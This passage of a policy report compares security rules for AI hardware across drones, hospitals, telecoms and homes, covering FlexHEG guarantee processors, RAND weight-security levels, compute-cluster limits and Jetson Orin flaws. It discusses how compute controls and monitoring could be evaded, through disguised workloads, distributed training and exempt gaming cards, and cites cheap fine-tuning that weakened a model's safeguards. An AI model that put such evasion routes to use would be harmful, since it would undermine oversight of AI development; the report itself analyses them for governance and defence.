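A cheap attack drone may fly once, for less than half an hour. Tamper-resistant hardware limits what the enemy can learn from the wreck but doesn't improve the drone's aim. Suppose the drone costs $500 and tamper resistance adds another $500. An army with $1 million could then buy 1,000 drones instead of 2,000, and they would have to hit their targets twice as often to do the same damage.

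A small drone may fall below level 1, the lowest level NSA's guidance covers, because losing one does not meaningfully reduce what the US government can do. NSA still suggests that programmes consider the level 1 protections. That is sensible for an armed drone, because an enemy who took control of it could use it against the soldiers who launched it.

What the enemy can learn depends mostly on how the army sets up the drone. If every drone carries the same secret key, one crash can expose the entire fleet. Some precautions cost very little:

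- Give each drone its own key, and stop trusting the key when the drone is lost.
- Load only the maps and targets needed for that flight.
- Keep secrets in memory that loses its contents when the power fails.
- Turn on secure boot, which Jetson modules have but the drone's maker must activate.

These measures don't hide the AI model, which has to be on the drone. An enemy who copies the model could look for camouflage that fools it, then use that camouflage against every drone with the same model. An army can replace the model regularly, which is probably cheaper than building strong physical protection around each copy.

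The argument for a lower tier is also weaker against a hostile supplier. Losing one drone matters little, but a back door in a chip that 10,000 drones share could ground all of them on the same day, so the fleet belongs in a much higher tier than any single drone. It would make sense for the rules to be strict about who makes the chip and writes its updates, but relaxed about its casing. Section 5949 works roughly this way, since it bars certain suppliers without requiring tamper resistance.

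Not all drones are expendable. In 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170, a secret reconnaissance aircraft, and later displayed what it said were copies. Such an aircraft carries sensors and software that took years to develop, which justifies using hardware that can resist attacks by a well-equipped laboratory.

### Suppliers that keep their influence

Suppliers of chips and AI models, like makers of network equipment, keep some influence after the sale and may also set conditions on use. Governments worry about a foreign state's influence through Huawei, and a dispute in the United States has extended the concern to a domestic company.

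The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, as a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

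The case concerns a model, but the same reasoning could apply to hardware. NVIDIA writes the firmware and drivers for its accelerators, and no army could easily replace that software. Isolating a system reduces NVIDIA's influence because the customer decides when to install updates, but it can't eliminate that influence, since a customer that refuses every update will eventually be running software with known flaws.

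## Proposals to build guarantees into AI chips and to grade data-centre security

A buyer of AI accelerators has to trust the manufacturer's firmware, even when the chips run on an isolated network. Some researchers want to put a second processor with a published design next to each AI chip, to check what the chip does. Others grade the security of the whole data centre. Both ideas are specific to AI computing, unlike most of the rules on medical devices, telephone networks and consumer products. The proposals sort hardware by the likely attacker or the amount of computing power, and neither has a separate tier for hospitals.

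### A processor that checks the AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design called FlexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They assume that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case rival states would want to check each other's AI work without revealing their own secrets.

The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves the chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory, so an attacker would have to break in before attaching an interposer, as in TEE.fail. If sensors detect a break-in, a circuit erases the secret keys and can disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger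 it remotely.

A developer could use the system to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10^24 operations:

1. Each guarantee processor counts its chip's operations and attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result.
2. The next device adds its own count and passes the receipt on. If three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^23 operations, the total is 9 × 10^23.
3. The last device signs a statement that the total is below 10^24.
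4. The regulator checks the signature. It learns neither the exact total nor how the model works.

An operator that accounts for every operation in a data centre this way can also show that none of its chips took part in a secret training run. Other receipts could show which data a developer used, or that a model's weights went only to approved chips. However, the processor can't detect intent. For example, a program that searches for security flaws does the same computation whether its user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

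Owners could use FlexHEG only to prove such claims, or governments could make it enforce rules. Those rules could include licensing, which would pose the same risk to hospitals as Offline Licensing. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the processor could block a chip if its owner has not installed an update for about three months. That deadline would be awkward for isolated military networks and for makers of medical scanners, who have to test each update first.

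### Starting with government buyers

Petrie and colleagues recommend introducing the technology through rules that governments already control:

- **Purchasing:** agencies could require tamper protection and attestation in chips for high-security uses, unless this made the chips too hard to buy.
- **Cloud standards:** the same features could become part of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.
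- **Export rules:** a government could require hardware security before a company runs sensitive models in a less trusted country, including a way to wipe the chips if that country seizes them.

Early versions might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor for all the server's chips, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a special enclosure. Starting this way is sensible because security-conscious buyers would pay for the first products and find many of their flaws. Hospitals might benefit later if cloud companies used the same hardware for all their customers.

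There is no established standard for tamper protection on AI chips that an agency could put into a contract. Requiring security through export rules has also become harder. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued rules that would have required some foreign data centres to protect model weights even from employees with physical access, but it withdrew them in May 2025.

### How close the technology is

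Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for controlling AI computing, including FlexHEG, on a four-point scale. Seven of them monitor chips, six verify claims about chips and seven enforce rules.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspections |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries |
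| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only after several governments sign |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along. Most of the mechanisms that are ready to use need the cooperation of the people being monitored. For example, software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

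On-chip metering would count a chip's operations in hardware. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small blocks.** About 10,000 security blocks spread across the chip each control a piece of its logic. With at most 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is physically exposed.
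- **One guarantee processor in an enclosure.** This is the FlexHEG design. It is easier to protect, but everything depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations to help engineers find faults. Adapting these counters would be cheapest, but firmware can reach them, so a dishonest owner has the best chance of falsifying the count.

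Ansari favours the existing counters for national rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosures for treaties between rivals. The same measurement would then have two levels of assurance.

The stronger designs are years away, and a defence ministry that required on-chip metering today could not buy chips that have it. Ansari relies on a 2024 estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the new chips would need 4 more years to spread widely. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments may have less power to demand them by then, because advanced chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few companies. Ansari thinks this concentration could weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. All these dates are rough.

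### What each attacker would mean for a tier

Ansari's three grades of attacker could be the basis for security tiers. The last column below applies them to the settings in this report.

| Attacker | Likely methods | Protection needed | Where this might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firms | Altered firmware, disguised workloads | Secure boot and signed firmware, which the H100 has | Cloud companies and locked hospital server rooms |
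| Well-funded private groups | Reading keys from power use, disrupting checks with voltage spikes | Circuits hardened like those in payment cards, or a sealed enclosure | Roadside base stations and field hospitals |
| States | Rewiring individual chips, back doors added during production | Inspections that reveal tampering, and control of the supply chain | Treaty sites and military data centres |

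The middle grade is a problem for the design with many small blocks. Payment cards use extra circuits to hide their power use and detect voltage spikes, and Ansari doubts that these circuits would fit into 40,000 transistors.

Against states, Ansari asks only for tamper-evident hardware, whereas Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that even states cannot break. The two positions are closer in practice, because Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that early enclosures would be imperfect and recommend random inspections for signs of tampering.

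Such inspections would not reveal a back door from the factory, so Aarne and Petrie also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If *n* devices have a back door, the chance of picking at least one of them is:

chance = 1 − 0.999^*n*

If 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance of testing at least one of them is 63%. If 100 are compromised, it is about 10%. The test must also recognise the back door. An attacker who wants to steal one model may need only one compromised device. The proposal therefore also assigns devices to customers at random, so that an attacker can't direct compromised ones to a chosen army or company.

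### RAND's five levels for model weights

Grading a data centre's security covers its staff, software and building as well as its chips. RAND, an American research organisation, published the best-known scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024). Each level describes the kind of attacker that a company should probably be able to stop from stealing its model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one operation |
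|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND's early recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and using confidential computing. SL5 would require measures such as isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. A terabyte of weights would take about three months to copy over a link limited to one megabit per second, although the same link could carry hundreds of chatbot answers at once. RAND concluded that no company could meet SL5 at the time and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

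The scale suits hospitals less well than it suits an army or an AI company with a secret model, because it grades protection against theft and barely covers keeping a service running. A hospital that uses a freely downloadable model has no weights to hide, so SL1 might be enough for the model. But its patient records need stronger protection, and a server failure could delay treatment. A regulator who used the scale for healthcare would have to add separate grades for protecting records and keeping services running.

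### What has followed in Washington

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres and assigned the work to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. It is unclear whether they have finished any.

The government has made more progress on plans for data centres. In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum will drive the construction of high-security computing facilities. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it also directs agencies to guard leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

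Mondaq, a legal news site, gives two of the deadlines. White House officials had 90 days to write a roadmap for computing resources that included the secure facilities. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, which could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and improving the physical security of data centres. The partnerships may help companies that already want better security, but companies that decline to take part have no new duties.

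Some people outside the government want it to go further. Johnson (2026) describes in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* a proposal from an August report to make AI a critical sector in its own right, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. The designation would give companies access to federal services and tools, and an AI data centre could qualify for special protection even if it served no hospital or army. In November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of leading AI companies should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

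Companies have voluntarily adopted parts of RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, for example, recommended different RAND levels for models with different dangerous abilities. The company decides when a model reaches each threshold, so the framework provides less assurance than an outside standard would.

### Exempting consumers by chip or by cluster

Most of these proposals leave consumers out. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards, even though the best ones are not dramatically weaker for AI than data-centre chips. They argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a large company stockpiling the cards, and that recalling those already sold would be impractical. If hoarding became a problem, distributors might have to prove that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary consumers.

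The alternative is to exempt small groups of chips, whatever their type. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has written a draft treaty that does this. In the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A larger group would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. The limit applies to processing and to memory, and exceeding either one is enough:

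- processing: 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP
- memory: 16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

The number comes from the time needed to train a model. At an optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, above which developers would need approval. They would take two years to reach 10^24, where the ban on training begins. Scher and colleagues add that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the threshold by accident.

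Gaming cards reach the limit for much less money:

| Card | TPP | Memory | Cards needed to exceed the processing limit | Cards needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |
| RTX 3060 | about 815 | 12 GB | 311 | 107 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |

Forty-eight RTX 4090s would cost about $77,000 at the launch price of $1,599 each, not counting the computers that house them. This is less than a sixth of the price of 16 H100s, although the slow links between the cards would still be a drawback in training a large model.

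No ordinary gamer owns 48 cards, so the limit protects individuals. It works less well for small businesses, because chips in the same place count together even if nobody uses them for AI. An internet café with 50 RTX 4090s would be over the limit, and so would one with 107 of the much cheaper RTX 3060s. A treaty would need an exception for such places or a better test of whether the cards work together.

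Hospitals could also exceed it. The draft gives three servers with eight H100s each in one building as an example of a group that needs monitoring. A large hospital might have to move its chips to a bigger data centre and use them remotely, which would make its AI services depend on a network connection. The draft also allows remote off-switches controlled by an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. It provides for exceptions to the training limits for medical technology, but monitoring would still apply. Sites sensitive for national security could get more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors, so the rules might accommodate an army more than a hospital.

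### Objections and replies

Extra security hardware can introduce new weaknesses. A flaw in the guarantee processor would be especially serious because all of the chip's data passes through it. States may also suspect a back door, as some cryptographers did with a random-number standard that the NSA had promoted. Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs that experts from rival countries review together. If the countries still didn't trust each other, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. That response is safe for a treaty, but it would be dangerous in a hospital because a fault in either processor could stop a working chip.

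Governments could abuse the controls, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". They would either require several major states to approve each rule or limit the hardware to proving claims. They also describe a set of basic uses that no authority could ever switch off, which could include approved medical programs. This would be valuable for critical sectors but hard to get right, because mistakes in a permanent rule would be difficult to fix.

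Chipmakers worry about lost sales, with some reason. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American calls for tracking features. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and argued against adding any. Petrie and colleagues reply that better security could open markets that export rules would otherwise close. Data-centre operators in countries that can't buy the chips any other way may accept that trade, but a Chinese buyer who can choose a domestic chip is unlikely to.

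More efficient algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. It would take 48 RTX 4090s to do the work of 16 H100s today, but at that rate 16 of the cards would be enough after one year and two after three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate of about sixfold a year, which would bring the number down to two cards after two years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict AI research, which is far more intrusive than restricting chips.

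Aarne and Petrie accept that small actors will catch up with today's models, but argue that actors with more chips will stay ahead and can use their better models for defence. This argument is plausible for cyberattacks, where a stronger model may find and repair flaws first, but weaker for abilities that remain dangerous however good the best models are. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that people already run freely downloadable models on consumer hardware. In one experiment he cites, as few as ten training examples were enough to weaken a model's safeguards, at a cost of under $0.20. Limits on cluster size would not catch such a small job.

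Developers can also spread training across many places. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one project, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognise. Aarne and Petrie reply that home computers are unlikely ever to train the most powerful models of their time, and that FlexHEG devices could detect attempts to split up a training run. But exempt gaming cards would have no guarantee processor to detect such attempts. The draft treaty counts chips that work together as one group, wherever they are, so inspectors would have legal authority to act, but they might not know the group existed.

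## One chip in four settings: how the rules compare

NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, the small AI module that Ukraine has found in Russian weapons, also suits household robots, medical scanners and radio equipment. The module offers the same security functions in all of them. NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* lists a root of trust, secure boot and encrypted storage among the functions of the AGX Orin, the largest version. But the company that builds the final product decides which functions to use. *Regulation, Policy and Cybersecurity* (Benson, Furnell and colleagues, 2021), a British study of hardware security, found that such functions often go unused in products. Compliance specialists told the researchers that cost and speed to market usually came first.

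Real products come close to all four settings:

- At home, the robotics company 1X runs its household robot NEO on Jetson Thor, the generation after Orin.
- In hospitals, NVIDIA describes an ultrasound system with a Jetson module inside the handheld probe.
- In mobile networks, NVIDIA offers Orin for research radio kits, but larger boards for commercial base stations.
- In the armed forces, the X10D reconnaissance drone uses an Orin chip alongside a Qualcomm processor, according to its maker, Skydio. The US Army ordered more than $52 million worth of these drones in March 2026, as ASDNews' *US Army Places $52+M Order for Skydio X10D* (2026) reports.

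### The rules side by side

The table shows the main rules four companies would face if each built one of these products around the same Orin module, including some rules that start in December 2027.

| | Home robot (EU) | Ultrasound scanner (EU and US) | Base station (EU) | Military drone (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Sale as a connected product | The maker's medical purpose | Sale as a connected product, and the supplier's links to a foreign state | A military purchase |
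| What they require | Secure defaults, updates and repair of vulnerabilities, from December 2027 | State-of-the-art security (EU); a patching plan and a software list (US) | The same as for the robot; some governments also exclude high-risk suppliers | The contract's security terms; no chips from three Chinese companies, from December 2027 |
| Who checks | Usually the maker. Unclear: a robot that obeys spoken requests may be in class I | A notified body (EU) or FDA (US) | The maker or a notified body. Unclear: the station's class. Governments assess the supplier | The military buyer |
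| How long support lasts | At least five years, unless people will use it for less time | Gap: no fixed minimum | The same as for the robot | Gap: only what the contract says |
| What happens on failure | The maker reports attacks within 24 hours; authorities can order a recall | The maker patches the device; FDA can tell hospitals to disconnect it | The same as for the robot; the operator has its own duties under NIS 2 | The army can ground the drone. Gap: no general duty to warn other users of the module |

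Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a maker must keep reporting attacks after a product's support period ends, but no longer has to repair the flaws. The authorities could therefore learn that attackers are breaking into old robots or base stations when nobody is required to provide a patch.

In 2024, the Pentagon added the X10D drone to its Blue UAS list of approved drones, so government units can buy it more easily. The U.S. Air Force says the listing shows that the drone meets security and capability requirements set by the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies.

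The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also applies to the module itself, because the Act covers components sold separately. Orin contains the main processor as well as the AI circuits, so it fits the class I description of a processor with security functions better than an H100 does. NVIDIA would have to assess the module even if every customer in Europe made scanners or weapons, because the exemptions for those products do not cover a general-purpose module.

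The robot's maker may be able to assess its own product even where NVIDIA needs an outside examination, because containing a class I module does not put the whole product in class I.

### Where each way of sorting goes wrong

Performance limits go out of date as chips improve. eWeek's *Nvidia Made Every Robot 7x Smarter and Way More Expensive* reports that Thor has 7.5 times the AI computing power of the generation before it. About half of that gain comes from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which the export formula takes into account. NVIDIA's advertised speeds also include the gain from skipping zeros, so the calculation starts by halving them:

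- AGX Orin: 275 ÷ 2 × 8 bits = a TPP of 1,100
- Thor: 2,070 ÷ 2 × 4 bits = a TPP of 4,140

Thor is 14% below the limit of 4,800 for chips not sold for data centres. Another improvement of the same size would bring a robot's module to about 15,600, almost level with the H100. The US government would then have to raise the limit or start controlling household robots the way it controls supercomputer parts.

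Sorting products by function ignores where they are used. A NEO robot would be in the same class in a private flat as in a care home, where a malfunction could leave several frail people without help.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security starts from the setting in its guidance of July 2026 on "edge AI", meaning AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data. Such devices often stand in public or uncontrolled places, where an attacker can get at the model. They may also miss updates while offline, and an autonomous machine may act faster than a person can intervene. The guidance gives different priorities to different users:

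- Homes and small businesses should look closely at their suppliers and at what their devices send to the cloud.
- Hospitals should monitor the AI model and guard against manipulated images that could cause a wrong diagnosis.
- Operators of critical infrastructure, including telephone networks, should watch for unusual behaviour, check where their parts come from and prevent one failure from spreading.
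- Armed forces should encrypt the models on their devices, give each autonomous system its own identity and protect field equipment against tampering.

This suits exposed devices better than a fixed product class does, but it is only advice. It also depends on the organisation knowing which of its devices contain AI, so the Canadian centre recommends making an inventory first.

Rules based on use have trouble with changes after the sale. Suppose a hospital buys a household robot to carry blood samples. The robot doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, so it is probably not a medical device, but a lost sample could delay treatment. The Cyber Resilience Act counts a change to a product as a "substantial modification" if it alters the intended purpose. Using an unchanged robot for a new job does not meet that definition. Even if the hospital reprogrammed the robot, the hospital would probably have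 no duties under the act unless it then supplied the robot to someone else.

A supplier's origin is weak evidence of the quality of its products. Orin comes from an American company, so it would pass the supplier checks in both the EU and the United States. Those checks would not have found the flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in its Jetson software in March 2026.

### Three ways a boundary fails

#### Ordinary products in critical work

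In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in the wreckage of an S-71M, a new Russian cruise missile. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* dates the packaging of one chip to October 2025, long after the export restrictions began. The agency believes Russia still can't fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). Russian engineers evidently consider a mass-market module good enough for a cruise missile.

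Makers of medical devices also use NVIDIA's ordinary product line, although NVIDIA sells a separate line, IGX, for industrial and medical customers. Medtronic chose IGX for GI Genius, a system for finding polyps in the bowel, according to NVIDIA's *Medtronic Accelerates Real-Time Medical AI*. The ultrasound probe contains a Jetson instead, perhaps because a handheld device needs a small, flexible module. Device law allows either choice, as long as the maker can show that the finished product is safe.

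#### Many small chips together

Each Thor module is below the export limit, but four have a combined TPP of 16,560, more than a single H100's. A buyer with a few hundred modules would have a lot of computing power. Like gaming cards, the modules would be a poor choice for training a large model, but they could run many copies of a smaller one.

This buyer would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory in one place. So would a care home with eleven robots that each use the larger Thor module, which has 128 gigabytes.

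#### One flaw in every tier

NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* describes the flaw from March 2026. Someone with physical access to the device can interfere with the commands it receives at startup, and may then be able to run their own code. The flaw affects hardware from the hobbyist Orin Nano kit to Thor and the AGX Orin Industrial, because all of them can run NVIDIA's Jetson Linux. A drone or scanner with different startup software may not be affected.

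NIST rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10 under the standard scoring formula. It would score 9.8 if an attacker could use it over the internet instead of needing physical access. The lower score is sensible for a robot in a locked flat, but an enemy who picks up a crashed drone already has physical access. An army that patched its equipment in order of these scores would fix the flaw too late.

Newer versions of Jetson Linux fix the problem, but the fix reaches a product only after its maker tests the new version and sends it out. The maker's duty to do so varies. The maker of a scanner that falls under section 524B must have a patching plan. The Cyber Resilience Act provides no such protection for a robot sold in the EU in 2026 unless someone substantially modifies it after December 2027.

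Warnings about one product may not reach users of another either. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a maker has to report an exploited flaw in a bought-in component only if attackers have exploited it in the maker's own product. If they attacked only household robots, a base-station maker using the same module would not have to report the flaw. NVIDIA would itself have to report an attack it knew about and inform affected users, but it might not know who they were, because a module may pass through a distributor and two equipment makers before it reaches a hospital.

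EU authorities can still step in after a boundary has failed. The Cyber Resilience Act lets them restrict or recall a product that meets all its requirements but still endangers people's health or essential services. In exceptional cases, the Commission can act for the whole EU, for example when attackers are exploiting a widely sold product in key sectors and the maker offers no patch. A recall would work well for a smart speaker, but recalling a module inside hundreds of scanners could take away equipment that patients need that week.

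### A common minimum or separate product lines

One remedy is to set a strong minimum for every product and add requirements for critical uses. The Canadian guidance describes its measures as a baseline and calls for extra controls where a failure would have severe consequences. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets governments add requirements for particular uses, including defence. Governments must consider a product's compliance with the act in public purchases, so the minimum should have some effect on what they buy even where they add no requirements.

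The alternative is to sell separate products to critical sectors. NVIDIA already does this to some extent:

| | Jetson Orin | IGX Orin |
|---|---|---|
| Intended customers | Makers of custom embedded products | Industrial and medical companies |
| Support for the operating system | Up to three years, on a best-effort basis | Long-term commercial support; up to ten years for the whole software stack |
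| Security fixes | Every quarter, on a best-effort basis | As needed |
| Hardware | Module for custom designs | Adds security hardening and separate safety circuits |

NVIDIA counts the ten years from the product's launch and offers IGX Orin only until 2033, so a hospital that bought a new IGX-based scanner in 2030 could have only three years of support left. The EU's five-year minimum would help that hospital more, but the scanner is exempt from it.

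The commercial and industrial Jetson AGX Orin modules have the same chip, connectors and software, according to *Jetson AGX Orin 64GB vs. Industrial* (Callaghan, 2026). They differ mainly in temperature range, expected lifetime, mechanical strength and protection against memory errors. The industrial module's memory protection could affect its vulnerability to Rowhammer, but a flaw in the shared chip or software affects both modules, as the March 2026 flaw did.

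#### Cost and delay

Reliable public figures for the cost of certifying an AI module are scarce, but the cost per module depends on how many are sold. If an assessment cost $1 million, it would add $1 to each module when spread over a million of them. Spread over 2,000 modules for a special hospital version, it would add $500 to each, twice the price of a small Orin development kit. The US Army could easily pay the $1 million, which would be about 2% of the X10D order, but a small company that makes ultrasound probes probably could not.

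A long assessment also uses up much of a module's time as the current model. Thor followed Orin after about three years, and the H100's validation took at least seventeen months. A validation that long would take up nearly half of the time between models, so buyers in the critical tier would get older hardware than anyone else. One common assessment would not remove the delay, but it would give makers a strong commercial reason to start early.

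The EU may reduce some of the duplication. According to its *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the European Commission planned to adopt a legal act in the last quarter of 2026 that would let certificates from the EU's Common Criteria scheme count towards compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. A maker that needed a certificate for government customers could then use the same evidence for ordinary sales.

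#### Supply for small markets

A special product line can also be discontinued early. NVIDIA's older Jetson modules use LPDDR4 memory, which became scarce and expensive in 2026. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reports that the supplier Connect Tech set 1 July 2026 as the deadline for final orders, with the last deliveries in July 2027. Connect Tech's *PCN #: CTIU-00115 / CTIU-00116* confirms that the discontinued modules include the industrial ones.

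NVIDIA's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* had promised much later dates for some of these modules:

| Module | Earlier date | Last deliveries | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Xavier Industrial | July 2031 | July 2027 | 4 years |
| TX2i (industrial) | April 2028 | July 2027 | 9 months |
| Xavier NX 8GB (commercial) | January 2028 | July 2027 | 6 months |

The module with the longest promised availability therefore lost the most time. A company that chose it for a scanner or a radar because of the 2031 date had about two months after CNX Software's report to order enough spares for the product's whole life. Otherwise, it would have to redesign the product and possibly have it approved again. By contrast, Connect Tech's *Jetson Product Lifecycle* now lists the commercial Orin modules until January 2032, two years later than NVIDIA's earlier date for the smaller ones.

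On this evidence, a common minimum is the better foundation, because the sectors already share the chip and its software, and a fix then reaches all of them. Separate versions make sense for features that most customers would not pay for, such as a sealed casing, a wide temperature range or ten years of support. A high minimum also makes sense because, as Benson and colleagues point out, compromised hardware usually can't be patched the way software can and has to be replaced.

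### An illustrative three-tier scheme

The scheme below is only an illustration. No government has proposed it, but most of its parts come from existing rules or guidance. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Where it applies | Requirements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common minimum | All AI hardware that can connect to a network or another device | Secure boot turned on, secure default settings, signed updates for at least five years | The maker's own assessment |
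| 2. Essential use | A failure could injure someone or interrupt a basic service | A list of hardware and software parts, and a fallback that works without the AI | Examination by an outside body |
| 3. Severe consequences | A failure could cause many deaths, a national outage or the loss of a military capability | Checks on suppliers, control over when updates are installed, and cryptography that can be replaced | Independent evaluation of the whole system and its supply chain |

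Two additional rules would depend on the device's exposure and could apply in any tier. If strangers can reach the device, it needs its own secret keys and either a seal that reveals tampering or a way to erase those keys. If strangers can run programs on the chip, the operator has to turn on error correction and the IOMMU, and keep critical functions on a separate chip.

The organisation that uses the hardware would choose the tier, since NVIDIA can't know where each module will end up. NSA's rule for military chips would prevent a weak part from undermining a strong one: a component could not be in a lower tier than another component that trusts it. The four products would then be graded as follows:

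- The household robot starts in tier 1 and moves to tier 2 if a care home relies on it.
- The ultrasound scanner is in tier 2, with the exposure addition if staff carry it between wards.
- A single base station is in tier 2 and needs protection against intruders. The system that updates all of an operator's stations is in tier 3.
- A cheap reconnaissance drone may need only tier 1 and its own keys, but the supplier and the update system for the whole fleet belong in tier 3.

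The legal precedents are uneven. Tier 1 is close to the Cyber Resilience Act, although the act does not explicitly require secure boot. In tier 2, outside examination has a precedent in EU medical-device law, and the software list has one in section 524B. The hardware list goes further than either law, and the fallback comes from the voluntary Canadian guidance. Tier 3 has precedents in binding supplier restrictions for telephone networks and US federal purchasing, and in the NSA's assurance levels for custom military chips, but nothing comparable exists for commercial AI modules.

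The exposure additions have the weakest basis. FIPS 140-3 grades physical protection, but only for cryptographic modules, and NVIDIA merely recommends the settings against Rowhammer. The rule that a product moves up a tier when its use changes would also be new. Without it, the hospital that uses a household robot to carry blood samples could keep treating the robot as a consumer product.

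## What NATO, the EU and national governments can each decide

No single authority could adopt all three tiers of such a scheme. The EU could make the common minimum a condition for selling AI hardware, but it can't tell an army which of its systems belong in tier 3. National governments can decide that, and NATO can help them agree, but NATO has no power over consumer robots.

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets governments depart from market rules to protect essential security interests in the arms trade, as long as they don't distort competition in products that are not specifically military. Few AI accelerators are specifically military, so a government could hardly use this article to favour a domestic chip for its hospitals. The EU's Court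 of Justice also limits the national security exception. It held in a 2020 case about phone and internet records that a government can't escape EU law merely by stating that a measure serves national security.

| Authority | What it can decide | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Security requirements for products on its market, duties of essential services, conditions for EU money | Which hardware an army trusts with national secrets |
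| NATO | Standards for equipment that has to work together, and the security of its own systems and purchases | Requirements for civilian products |
| EU member states | Accreditation of secret systems, product certificates, supervision of hospitals and operators, military purchases | Extra cybersecurity conditions for selling a product that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act |

NATO has some indirect influence on civilian services. In 2016, its members agreed on seven baseline requirements for national resilience, which include working civil communications and the ability to treat large numbers of casualties. Each government decides how to meet these requirements.

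### How EU laws exclude defence

The AI Act does not cover AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and products specifically designed to process classified information. The AI Act's exclusion depends mainly on how someone uses the system, and the Cyber Resilience Act's on why the maker designed or changed the product.

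The difference matters for dual-use hardware, which has both civilian and military uses. An example would be a camera drone that a company builds around NVIDIA's Orin module, with an added program that recognises people and vehicles.

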